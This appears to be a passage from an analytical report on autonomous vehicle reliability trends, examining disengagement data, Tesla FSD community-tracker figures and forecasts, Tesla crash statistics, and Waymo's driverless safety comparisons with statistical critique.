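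Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, fitted a plain exponential in calendar time to the same two years. Waymo's disengagement rate fell by about 2% a month, a doubling time of 33 months for reliability. But the monthly counts had about twice the variance expected from independent failures. After allowing for this, they could not distinguish the trend from zero, and the 95% interval runs from a doubling every 13 months to a slow decline in reliability. They did find improvement at Cruise and Pony.ai.

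Later work also used data from these two years. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) fitted them with a Weibull growth model, which also assumes a finite number of failures. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) presents a public repository and describes cleaned disengagement data that also end in November 2019. So none of these fits includes the sharp drop in Waymo's miles per disengagement in 2021.

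### Waymo's mileage and its doubling time

Waymo's longer record allows a rough check of the Musa-Okumoto model. Its reported California test mileage adds up to about 0.76 million miles by the middle of the 2016 reporting year and 4.4 million by the middle of 2020, a 5.8-fold increase with a doubling time of 19 months. Waymo's miles per disengagement also rose 5.8-fold between those years, so they had the same doubling time. On these figures, every 150 miles of testing added about one mile between disengagements.

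The close match is partly luck, because the figures for the three years in between are 20% to 42% below that line. The yearly changes are also mixed evidence that progress depends on mileage. Waymo drove less in 2017 and its miles per disengagement barely improved, then in 2018 it drove more than three times as far and its miles per disengagement nearly doubled. But in 2020 it drove less than half as far as in 2019, and its miles per disengagement more than doubled.

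Waymo also did only part of its testing in California. By 2020 it had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and over 10 billion in simulation, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020). Even so, the record is compatible with the 19-month doubling time mostly reflecting how fast Waymo was expanding its testing.

The same line gives about 40,000 miles per disengagement for 2021, when Waymo reported 8,000. With a positive θ, the Musa-Okumoto model can't produce a fall in miles per disengagement, because it treats testing as one continuous process of repair. The new vehicle may have introduced new faults.

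Zhao and colleagues had warned about this kind of problem. An improving trend does not mean that every update is an improvement, and a model fitted to past failures can't detect a bad update until new failures occur. Zhao's team recommends growth models for planning road tests but not for deciding whether a car is safe, partly because safety drivers may grow complacent as the software improves.

### Karpathy's "march of nines"

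Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, called progress a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, and reaching 99% and then 99.9% adds a second and a third. "Every single nine is a constant amount of work," he said.

Each additional nine of reliability cuts the failure rate tenfold. If every nine takes the same amount of work, reliability grows exponentially with effort, and a team that does the same amount of work every year improves exponentially over time. Karpathy estimated that Tesla went through "maybe three nines or two nines" in about five years. That would mean reliability doubled every six to nine months, though he was recalling loosely and said he didn't know the exact number.

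Even exponential progress can take a long time at this pace. Suppose each attempt is a ten-mile trip. A car that completes 90% of its trips without a failure, or one nine, drives 100 miles per failure. The average American vehicle drives about 300,000 miles per police-reported crash, or 30,000 trips. That is about four and a half nines. At Tesla's pace, the other three and a half would take six to nine years. Karpathy used the idea to explain why demos don't impress him. He had a near-perfect ride in a Waymo car around 2014 and thought the technology was very close.

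His account seems to contradict the Musa-Okumoto model only if effort is measured in test miles, since each nine takes about ten times as many miles as the one before. The model also assumes that the failure rate falls by a fixed percentage per failure found, so each nine takes the same number of failures, ln 10/θ. The next table uses the same values as the earlier example.

| Miles per failure | Extra test miles needed | Failures to find and repair |
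|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 900,000 | 230 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 9 million | 230 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 90 million | 230 |

Karpathy's rule follows from the Musa-Okumoto model if "work" means repairing faults and each repair takes about as long as the last, but it contradicts the model if "work" means driving until the faults show up. A company with plenty of recorded failures and too few engineers to fix them would therefore take about the same time to reach each nine. If its engineers were instead waiting for the next failure, each nine would take ten times as long as the last, unless the fleet grew to match.

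### Why rare situations matter

The number of miles needed to add a nine depends on how many kinds of rare situation the car mishandles, and how rare they are. Suppose there are 100 kinds that each occur once per million miles, 100 that each occur once per ten million, and so on. The once-per-million kinds together cause a failure every 10,000 miles. After engineers fix those, the next group still causes a failure every 100,000 miles. Fixing that group takes another 100 repairs but ten times as much driving.

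This pattern leads to Musa-Okumoto growth. If a situation occurs r times per mile, the chance that the car still hasn't met it after τ miles is e^(−rτ). If engineers fix every problem the first time they see it, the situation contributes r e^(−rτ) to the expected failure rate. With c kinds of situation for each unit of ln r, the total is c∫e^(−rτ)dr, or c/τ. The mean distance between failures is then τ/c, which grows in proportion to the miles driven.

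Reliability grows differently with other mixtures of common and rare faults. If all the remaining faults are about equally rare, the failure rate falls exponentially with miles, and each nine takes the same amount of driving. If rarer kinds of fault are more numerous, progress is slower than in the Musa-Okumoto model. For example, if there are about three times as many kinds at each tenfold step in rarity, the distance between failures grows as the square root of miles tested, so each nine takes 100 times as much driving as the last.

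*A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (Perrone, 2024) assumes growth at this rate or slower. Perrone, who runs a robotics company, uses the Crow-AMSAA model, in which the distance between failures rises as a power of the miles tested. In one example, reaching the target takes 4 trillion test miles if the power is 0.5 and about 10^21 if it is 0.3. He assumed these powers instead of fitting them to data, so the example mainly shows how sensitive such forecasts are to the power chosen. Waymo's California record from 2016 to 2020 corresponds to a power of about 1, but the drop in 2021 doesn't fit any rising power law.

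Companies can also use simulation to test many variations of a rare situation without waiting to meet them on the road, which might keep the work per nine constant even as failures become rarer. But Merkel notes that the interesting scenes often come from real disengagements, and suggests that simulation may ultimately be an "amplifier" for road testing. If so, a car still has to encounter most kinds of problem on the road at least once.

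A repair might also cover many kinds of situation at once. In the interview, Patel raised the argument that much of the decade spent on self-driving went into building basic perception and common sense, which newer AI models already have. A car with such a model might respond sensibly to a person waving it down the road without having trained on that case. In the Musa-Okumoto model, this would be a larger θ. Karpathy was not fully convinced. He said current models still have many gaps, and he didn't think they generalise so well out of the box. He expected products to keep running into "pockets of behavior that need patching".

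### Data that could separate the explanations

To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need the fleet's total mileage at each failure, which Merkel asked California to collect. They would also need the software version, the engineering hours spent on repairs, and whether engineers had already fixed that kind of failure. If most failures on a mature system are of kinds that nobody has seen before, many rare situations remain to be found, whereas if old kinds keep coming back, the repairs aren't working.

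The most informative case would be a company that keeps its test mileage flat for several years while its engineers work at the same pace. Under the Musa-Okumoto model, the company's yearly growth factor would fall towards 1, as it does for the steady company in the first table. If each nine takes the same work and the engineers don't run out of failures to study, it would stay constant.

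## Owners' logs of Tesla's driver-assistance software

California's disengagement reports never covered Tesla's driver-assistance software, because the state excluded systems below Level 3. Tesla sells the software as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It steers, brakes and changes lanes on highways and in cities while the driver supervises. Tesla doesn't publish how often drivers take over, and the best public record comes from owners who log their own drives.

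### The FSD Community Tracker

Elias Martinez, an early FSD tester, runs the FSD Community Tracker, a website that pools these logs. *‘Elon is gambling’* (Hetzner, 2025) describes how volunteers use the car's screen to record each problem as it happens and upload the data later. METR draws on the tracker's data to estimate a doubling time for self-driving.

The FSD Community Tracker counts a disengagement when the driver has to steer, brake or accelerate to correct the car. A light tap on the accelerator to speed the car up doesn't count. A disengagement is critical if safety was at stake, such as when the car was about to hit something, run a red light or drive on the wrong side of the road. It is non-critical if the car was only in the wrong lane or holding up another driver. The volunteer driver decides which category applies, and nobody replays the scene in a simulator to check.

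The sample is tiny, at 150,000 miles in total according to Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving data makes Elon Musk lower expectations* (2024), when Tesla claimed 1.6 billion miles of FSD driving. The sample also isn't random, since the volunteers are mostly keen, experienced users who choose when to turn the system on. If a driver knows that FSD mishandles a certain junction and switches it off beforehand, the tracker records no failure. As drivers come to trust the software, they may use it on harder roads, which makes its results look worse. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of safety evidence for European regulators, warns of the same selection effects in the company's own data. In that data, highways made up 73% of FSD miles in early 2024 and 62% in late 2025.

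Tesla has also given drivers a reason not to intervene, because the car now counts how far they have gone without taking over. InsideEVs' *Critics Slam Tesla's Gamification Of FSD As Driver Hits 25,000-Mile Streak* reports that some owners ignore minor errors to protect their streaks. Others have found ways to take control without ending a streak, such as pressing the "park" button while moving. If tracker volunteers do either of these things, their miles per disengagement will rise without any change in the software.

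### Six versions in four years

In 2026 Dominik Roth published an analysis of the tracker on his blog. He downloaded the data behind its charts. For each major release he chose the version with the most data, and he included an average for all of version 14. He doesn't give release dates, so the table adds approximate ones, and it also lists the car computer each version mainly ran on. HW3 and HW4 are Tesla's third and fourth generations of computer.

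| Version | In use | Computer | Miles per critical disengagement | Factor on the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.12.2 | from spring 2022 | HW3 | 128 | – |
| 11.4.4 | from mid-2023 | HW3 | 208 | 1.62 |
| 12.6.4 | by April 2025 | HW3 | 209 | 1.01 |
| 13.2.9 | from May 2025 | HW4 | 395 | 1.89 |
| 14.2.2.5 | from winter 2025–26 | HW4 | 1,051 | 2.66 |
| All of version 14 | October 2025 to June 2026 | HW4 | 1,950 | 1.86 |

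Miles per critical disengagement rose 15-fold in just over four years between the first and last figures, a doubling time of about a year. But the measure plateaued before rising in jumps. Its doubling time was about four years up to April 2025, then a little over four months for the next 14 months. Extrapolating the trend in early 2025 would have missed nearly all the growth that followed.

The change of computer exaggerates the first jump, from 209 to 395 miles. TeslaFi's *Software Tracker*, a log of updates to owners' cars, shows versions 12.6.4 and 13.2.8 going out in the same software releases in April 2025. Older cars received 12.6.4 and newer cars received 13.2.8, so the jump partly compares two computers at about the same time. The plateau also depends on which version represents the twelfth release. Roth's data give 273 miles for the 12.5 versions, and using that figure would turn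 the plateau into a slow climb.

The last step, from 1,051 to 1,950 miles, has a different problem because it compares a single version with all of version 14, which includes that version. The two main groups within version 14, 14.2 and 14.3, averaged 1,642 and 1,750 miles. The overall average is higher than both, probably because it includes an exceptionally high early figure for version 14.1.

### Roth's doubling time and forecast

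Roth fitted an exponential curve to these six points, giving each point twice the weight of the one before, and got a doubling time of 0.97 years. The last point, the version 14 average, has slightly more than half the total weight, so the estimate depends heavily on it. This is one person's analysis, with published code but no peer review.

Some of the dates in the code are also wrong. Version 12.6.4 is listed in mid-2023 and version 13.2.9 in mid-2024, but both date from 2025, and version 11.4.4 is listed about a year too early. With the dates in the table, the same method gives a doubling time of about nine months. The corrected dates make recent progress look faster and the plateau longer, so a single exponential describes the record less well.

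Roth says Waymo removed its safety drivers at about 30,000 city miles per disengagement. He converted this to 48,000 miles on all roads by assuming that 62% of the tracker's miles were in cities, then extrapolated the curve to that level. His central forecast is that Tesla will reach it around 2031, with a 90% range of 2030 to 2033. He says the 90% interval for miles per critical disengagement spans a factor of roughly 100 by 2032, but his published formula gives a factor of about 17. Both intervals assume that the exponential trend continues, though it stopped for nearly two years during the plateau.

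The 48,000-mile target is uncertain. For version 14.2, Roth's code gives 696 miles per critical disengagement in cities and 1,642 on all roads. Both figures can be right only if cities made up at most 42% of the miles, and the share could be that high only if highways produced no critical disengagements. With a 42% share, his conversion would put the target at about 71,000 miles. The two companies' figures also count different events, because Waymo's trained safety drivers and Tesla's volunteers decide for themselves when to take over.

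### Musk's "exponential improvement"

On 13 January 2025, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, shared the tracker's data and wrote, "This is what exponential improvement looks like." Highway miles per intervention had risen from 85 with version 12.5 to 724 with version 13.2.

Two data points can't show that growth is exponential, and the size of the increase depended on which roads and versions were compared. According to *Elon Musk praises the 'exponential improvement' he's seeing in Tesla's full self-driving* (Hetzner, 2025), the city figure rose only from 21 miles to 40. Some of the version 12.5 data predated September 2024, when Tesla replaced its hand-written highway code with a neural network. Highway progress looked much more linear when measured from that change.

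Hetzner gives 85 miles per critical intervention on highways and 21 in cities, but these figures probably include all disengagements. Electrek (2025) reports that version 12.5 averaged 183 miles per critical disengagement on all roads. If Hetzner's figures covered only critical disengagements, the average for all roads would have to lie between 21 and 85.

When Musk posted, volunteers had logged only 8,000 miles on version 13. By early February they had logged nearly twice as many, and the highway figure had fallen to 624 miles per critical disengagement. On all roads, version 13 averaged 489 miles, 2.7 times the version 12.5 figure, but Tesla had promised five to six times. By July, version 13.2.9 was at about 340 miles, according to Hetzner. That is 30% below the 489, which also includes city driving, unlike Musk's 724. Roth's later figure for the same version, 395, is also below 489.

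### The version 14.1 spike

Version 14.1 reached a small group of early-access users in October 2025, and the tracker soon showed more than 9,200 miles per critical disengagement, up from 441 for version 13. According to Wall Street Pit's *Tesla Nears Breakthrough*, the investment bank Piper Sandler treated this as a 20-fold improvement and called Tesla "very close" to driving without supervision. The figure fell by more than 80% after version 14.2 went to the rest of the HW4 fleet in North America.

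Roth considered three explanations: new users who intervened more often, worse software, and too little data behind the first figure. The table uses his figures for testers with at least 50 miles. His text says the peak of about 9,300 miles is for city driving, but his code shows that it covers all roads. The last column multiplies miles per critical disengagement by the share of drives that had one. For version 13.2, that is 444 × 3.5%, or about 16 miles. If no drive had more than one critical disengagement, this equals the average length of a drive.

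| Version | Drives with no critical disengagement | Miles per critical disengagement, all roads | In cities | Implied miles per drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.2 | 96.5% | 444 | 217 | 16 |
| 14.1 | 99.8% | 9,263 | 4,109 | 19 |
| 14.2 | 98.9% | 1,642 | 696 | 18 |
| 14.3 | 99.0% | 1,750 | 853 | 18 |

After version 14.1, the share of drives with a critical disengagement rose more than fivefold, from 0.2% to 1.1%, and miles per critical disengagement fell by about the same factor. With drives averaging about 18 miles, the two measures carry nearly the same information. Roth points out that the share of drives without a critical disengagement barely moved, from 99.8% to 98.9%, and concludes that the software had not got worse, but that share looks stable only because it is close to 100%.

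The small amount of data is a better explanation. If the 9,263-mile figure were based on a single critical disengagement, its 95% interval would run from about 1,700 to 366,000 miles, almost low enough to include the version 14.2 figure. If it were based on four, the lower end would be about 3,600 miles, and chance alone would be an unlikely explanation. Roth doesn't give the number of critical disengagements. He says the interval was very wide, but his code gives 9,138 to 9,388 miles. If failures are independent, an interval that narrow would require about 21,000 critical disengagements and nearly 200 million miles of driving.

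Including testers with under 50 miles triples the share of version 14.1 drives with a critical disengagement, from 0.2% to 0.6%, which is another sign of fragility. Including them doesn't change the share for version 14.2. This is evidence against the idea that inexperienced users caused the fall.

Roth also compared 17 testers who had usable data on both version 13 and version 14. Their share of drives without a critical disengagement rose by 1.6 percentage points on average, and it rose for 12 of the 17. This is some evidence that version 14 was better than version 13, but it doesn't show whether 14.2 was worse than 14.1. The comparison leaves out anyone without a critical disengagement on either version, and 76% of the version 14 tester records had none. Roth puts the overall gain from version 13 to version 14 at five to eight times, but his figures support only about four or five.

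Early figures had been too high before. In August 2024, version 12.5 averaged 331 miles per critical disengagement, based on only 1,591 miles and about five disengagements. It later averaged 183. Version 13 also started high. Chance should make early figures too low as often as too high, so part of the reason may be that the enthusiasts who get new versions first drive easier routes or intervene less. People are also more likely to publicise a high figure.

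Roth found one probable regression. The share of drives with no disengagement of any kind fell from 83% in version 14.2 to 65% in version 14.3, a drop he attributes to a faulty build, 14.3.2. He sees a recovery in 14.3.3. But according to Basenor's *FSD V14.3.3 Now Tracks Your Intervention-Free Driving Stats*, that build also introduced a counter that rewards drivers for not intervening, so some of the recovery could come from drivers choosing to intervene less.

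### Tesla's own crash figures

Tesla publishes crash rates for FSD. It classes a collision as major if an airbag or another restraint that can't be reset deploys, and as minor if the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds without such a deployment. Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before impact, whoever was at fault. A crash therefore still counts if the driver takes over at the last second.

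| Figures | Major collisions | FSD miles | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–October 2024, HW4 cars | 106 | 422 million | 3.98 million |
| January–October 2025, HW4 cars | 382 | 1.91 billion | 5.01 million |
| Report of November 2025 | 715 | over 3.6 billion | 5.11 million |
| Report of October 2026 | 1,579 | 9.48 billion | 6.01 million |

All four rows are for North America. The first two are totals across the road types in *Article 39*, the third comes from Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025), and the fourth from Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km*.

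For the HW4 cars, miles per major collision rose 26% in a year, which is a doubling time of three years. Because there were so few collisions in 2024, the 95% interval runs from a doubling every 19 months to almost no improvement. The mix of roads also changed, and if the 2025 cars had driven the 2024 mix, the gain would have been 36%. Most of the gain came from city streets. On the roads Tesla calls urban collectors, miles per major collision rose from 1.5 million to 2.6 million. On highways they fell from 9.9 million to 8.5 million, but that change could be due to chance.

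Between the reports of November 2025 and October 2026, miles per major collision under human supervision rose by 18%, which implies a doubling time of about four years. In the volunteers' tracker, version 14 went four or five times as far between critical disengagements as version 13. The crash rate had less room to improve because drivers were already preventing many crashes that earlier versions would have caused, and because better software can't prevent every crash that another road user causes.

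Tesla's October 2026 report puts the US average at 660,164 miles per major collision, one-ninth of the distance for FSD. Tesla estimates this average by dividing national mileage by the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle was towed. That count includes vehicles whose airbags did not deploy, which makes the average driver look worse. Teslas driven manually with active safety features, such as automatic braking, cover 2.03 million miles per major collision, so FSD's advantage over similar cars is about threefold. Even this comparison doesn't adjust for weather, traffic or time of day.

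Tesla has released other figures, calculated on different bases. In September 2026 it said that cars using FSD in Europe had crashed 4.1 times less often than manually driven ones over 100 million km, according to *Tesla FSD в 4 раза безопаснее людей* (2026). Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment* gives 6.36 million miles per crash in the third quarter of 2025 for Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system. Hetzner's figure of 7.44 million for the first quarter is probably from the same series, although he attributes it to FSD.

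Outsiders can't check any of these rates. Tesla redacts the crash descriptions in 99.9% of its reports to the federal regulator, according to Artvoice's *Tesla Autopilot Hits A Record 207 Crashes In A Single Month*, so the public files don't show whether FSD or Autopilot was driving, or which software version was running.

### From critical disengagements to crashes

Roth divides Tesla's then-current figure of 5.3 million miles per major crash by the tracker's 1,950 miles per critical disengagement, which gives about 2,700 critical disengagements for every major crash. The crashes in this ratio happened while humans were intervening, and nobody knows how many of the 2,700 disengagements would have become crashes if the driver had not taken over. The ratio therefore can't be read as the chance of a crash without intervention.

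Suppose 1% of them would have deployed an airbag if no driver had been there to intervene. That would add 27 major crashes in 5.3 million miles, bringing the total to one every 190,000 miles, far worse than Tesla's estimate for the average American driver. If the share were 0.1%, there would be one every 1.4 million miles or so, twice as good as that average. The software would match the average driver at a share of about 0.26%, and neither the tracker nor Tesla's crash reports can show whether the actual share is higher or lower.

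The ratio also changes over time. Dividing Tesla's November 2025 crash figure by the 395 miles between disengagements for version 13.2.9 gives about 13,000, nearly five times Roth's ratio. The ratio fell to Roth's value because disengagements became rarer much faster than supervised crashes did. The crash and disengagement figures also come from different drivers on different roads, since Tesla's figure covers its whole North American fleet and the tracker's covers a few hundred volunteers.

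Driverless miles provide more direct evidence. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* reports that Tesla's taxis drove 3.1 million miles without a driver from January to October 2026 and had no airbag deployments. The 95% upper limit on the deployment rate is therefore about one per million miles. But those taxis operate in a few chosen cities, so the limit doesn't apply to owners' cars, which may be driven on any road.

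### The claim for version 15

Tesla began to release version 15 on 21 November 2026 and said that it had improved the "critical intervention rate by 25x". *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) notes that the company hasn't defined a critical intervention or said what it compared the new version with. A 25-fold gain over the tracker's version 14 average would mean about 49,000 miles per critical disengagement, which Roth's curve reaches around 2031.

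The tracker can test a claim this large fairly quickly. Electrek reported that volunteers had logged 40,000 miles on version 13.2.9. That distance would produce about 20 critical disengagements at version 14's average rate, but fewer than one if the claim is right. A count of 20 would therefore refute the claim, while a count of zero would show a large improvement without establishing its full size, because the 95% interval would start at about 11,000 miles per critical disengagement, well below 49,000.

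## Crashes, deaths and distance driven by driverless fleets

The crash rates of driverless cars don't depend on a human at the wheel, unlike Tesla's figures for supervised driving. Most of the evidence is about Waymo, because other companies publish little or nothing about their driverless mileage.

### What a distance without a death can prove

If a fleet's true death rate is r per mile, its chance of driving D miles without a death is e^(−rD). The 95% upper limit on r is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving e^(−rD) = 0.05 gives r = (ln 20)/D, or about 3/D. As long as the fleet has no deaths, the limit halves each time its mileage doubles, even if the cars never improve.

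*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to go to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. It treated each mile as a trial with probability R of no death. After n miles without a death, the confidence is C = 1 − R^n, so n = ln(1 − C)/ln R. For 95% confidence and the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. The 3/D rule, which divides 3 by the death rate per mile, gives the same answer. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

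Measuring the death rate takes much longer than setting a limit on it. Estimating the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires data on (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At the human death rate, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many. Waymo was driving over 4 million miles a week in March 2026, according to Waymo (2026), and at that pace 8.8 billion miles would take about 40 years.

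Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, according to its safety page, so it must have passed 275 million soon afterwards. But the calculation assumes that neither the system nor its use changes, as Lorenzo Strigini points out in an exchange (Jones 2025, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). Waymo has changed its software, vehicles and cities, and more than a third of its miles date from the first half of 2026. If only those recent miles count, the upper limit on the death rate would be about 3 per 100 million miles even with no deaths, nearly three times the national rate.

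### Deaths involving self-driving cars

Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in 2018 with a safety driver aboard, so that death counts as one from supervised driving. No national rule required such crashes to be reported until 2021. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found no fatal crash of a Level 4 vehicle in the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. In 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, but she survived.

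At least two people have since died in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a row of vehicles waiting at a red light in San Francisco, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another car. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, was then hit by another vehicle and died.

Whether Waymo's record is free of deaths therefore depends on how deaths are counted. The table assumes these were the only two fatal crashes through June 2026. As a worst case, the last row uses Waymo's own count of crashes with a serious injury or a death, which works out to three.

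| What counts | Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Per 100 million miles | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal crashes that the Waymo caused | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Fatal crashes that involved a Waymo | 2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| All crashes with a serious injury or a death | 3 | 1.1 | 2.9 |

Human crashes have to be counted by the same rule. Teoh and colleagues count 4,895 drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles of non-freeway driving in Waymo's cities, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is about twice the national death rate, partly because a two-car crash counts twice. At that rate, human drivers covering Waymo's distance would have been in about six fatal crashes. The chance of two or fewer would be 6%, so Waymo's record looks better than average but just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

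Counting only crashes that the driver caused lowers the human rate too. If other people caused a third of those fatal crashes, human drivers would have caused about four over the same distance, and the chance of their causing none would be 2%. Whether the record passes the test therefore depends on which crashes count. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to report deaths as a separate category.

Waymo's published crash rates include crashes regardless of fault and classify each one by the worst injury to anyone involved. In July 2026 a car in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian, then crossed into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. If the police classed the pedestrian's injury as serious, this would count as a serious-injury crash for Waymo, although its car never touched the pedestrian. Human drivers' crashes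 count in the same way, so the comparison is fair as long as both counts follow the rule.

### Waymo's safety studies

In December 2023 a team led by Waymo's Kristofer Kusano compared 7.1 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles with human crash rates in those areas. Waymo's cars had three crashes with injuries, or 0.41 per million miles, against 2.78 for human drivers, according to techyes. This is an 85% reduction, but the 95% interval is wide, from 56% to 97%, because there were only three crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the journal version of the study found 80% fewer crashes with injuries and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police.

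The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, instead counted insurance claims by third parties for damage or injury, which come closer to measuring fault than crash counts do. It compared them with claims against human drivers from the same postcodes. Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property claims and no injury claims over the first 3.8 million miles. The follow-up covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with human drivers in the newest cars, which have more safety features. These four reductions were statistically significant.

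Kusano's team extended its comparison to 56.7 million miles and split the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction, 96%, was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo now updates a similar comparison on its safety page every few months. It takes its own crash data from federal reports and the human crash rates from police records and traffic counts in the same counties, leaving out freeways. It weights the human rates towards the districts where its cars drive most. It also assumes that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police.

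| Data through | Driverless miles | Fewer serious-injury crashes | Fewer airbag crashes | Fewer injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 22 million | – | 84% | 73% |
| Early 2025 | 56.7 million | 85% | – | – |
| June 2025 | 96 million | 91% | 79% | – |
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 92% | 83% | 82% |
| March 2026 | over 220 million | 94% | 82% | 82% |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 95% | 82% | 82% |

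The rows come, in order, from Waymo (2024), Harvey (2025) in *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, EVMagz, Waymo's safety page as of March 2026, Waymo (2026) and the latest version of the safety page. "Serious-injury" here includes deaths.

### From 85% to 92%

The serious-injury column seems to show rapid progress. Waymo's rate fell from 15% of the human rate in early 2025 to 8% in December 2025, which would mean that the distance between serious crashes doubled in about a year.

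These percentages are based on very few crashes. For December 2025, Waymo reports 92.11% fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, or 35 fewer. That implies 3 actual crashes against 38 expected, since 3/38 = 0.079 and 38 − 3 = 35. The 85% figure implies about two crashes where human drivers would have had 13. So over the period of apparent doubling, Waymo's total rose from about two serious crashes to three, while the expected number tripled because the cars drove three times as far.

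The two figures also overlap, since the first 56.7 million miles are part of the 170.7 million. Two crashes happened in the first 56.7 million miles and one in the next 114 million. If three crashes were spread at random over the whole distance, two or more would fall in the first third about a quarter of the time, which is too often for this split to count as evidence of improvement.

The reduction in serious-injury crashes later rose to 94% and then 95% without any new serious-injury crashes. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) gives 45 fewer crashes as of March 2026, and Waymo gives 55 fewer as of June. Both figures again imply a total of three serious-injury crashes. At the earlier rate, the expected number in the first half of 2026 would be 1.8, and the chance of none would be 17%.

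That zero may rise, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only once it has a police report that describes it as serious, and lists it as "unknown" until then. In June 2026 a speeding SUV hit a Waymo waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, and an ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital with serious injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. If Waymo still listed this crash as unknown when it updated its page, the crash could raise the total to four.

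Waymo also changed its methods along the way (Waymo, 2025). In October 2024 it began to review injury reports by hand and to adjust the human rates for where its cars drove. It added Austin to the comparison in March 2025 and Atlanta in 2026. In June 2025 it stopped displaying police-reported crashes, for which it had claimed much smaller reductions, explaining that California's police records miss many minor crashes. The human injury rate for San Francisco also fell from 7.47 to 6.71 per million miles between the December 2025 and June 2026 figures. All of these changes can move the percentage reduction even if Waymo's cars drive as before.

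### Has the crash rate fallen?

Less serious crashes happen often enough to allow a better test. Subtracting the December 2025 totals from the June 2026 totals leaves 100.6 million miles, which are the newest except for some older miles from Atlanta. The crash counts are again calculated from Waymo's percentages.

| | Through December 2025 | January to June 2026 | Change in rate per mile | 95% interval |
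|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes | 122 | 61 | −15% | −38% to +15% |
| Crashes with an airbag deployment | 48 | 32 | +13% | −28% to +77% |

Neither rate clearly changed. The injury rate may have improved a little and the airbag rate worsened, but chance could explain both.

Progress may have been faster earlier. Teoh and colleagues count only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of these crashes fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, a doubling time of 21 months for the distance between crashes. The rate fell by about 40% in both Phoenix and San Francisco, so the addition of new cities doesn't explain the drop. But there were only 16 crashes in 2023, and the 95% interval includes no change. The rate of injury crashes fell more, from six in about 9 million miles to eight in about 40 million. The statistical evidence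 for that drop is borderline, and another seven crashes in the study had injuries of unknown severity.

Waymo moved into new cities and districts over this period. If the roads there were harder to drive, its cars could have improved somewhat even though the rate stayed flat.

As with Tesla's crash rate, the room for improvement is limited because other people cause most of the crashes. In Teoh and colleagues' data, the Waymo was clearly or possibly the main contributor in only 10 of 64 crashes. Eliminating all ten would cut the rate by 16%, much less than one halving. Unless the cars also get much better at avoiding other drivers' mistakes, total crashes can't keep falling exponentially for long.

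### Criticism of the comparisons

Most of the researchers behind these studies work for Waymo or worked with it. The IIHS study was independent, but it had to use Waymo's mileage figures. IIHS researchers read the reports of 977 incidents across all companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers on similar roads (95% interval 60% to 75%).

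The result depends heavily on that judgement. The 64 Waymo crashes include 39 marked "maybe", and leaving those out would make the reduction 88%. Counting all 372 driverless Waymo crashes in the sample, however minor, would make Waymo's crash rate about 80% higher than the human rate. That comparison would be unfair to Waymo, since people rarely report a scratched bumper.

The choice of human drivers for comparison matters just as much. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and IIHS uses 1.27. Waymo's assumption about unreported injuries explains only part of the gap, because without it the figure would still be about 4.6. Waymo also weights its rate towards the dense districts where its cars drive, while IIHS averages over the whole urban area. Some weighting is sensible, since dense districts have more crashes per mile. By Waymo's approach,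 its cars have 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the city, and by IIHS's they have 76% fewer.

IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but this was based on two crashes in just over half a million miles. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles there and reported an injury-crash rate 84% lower than that of human drivers.

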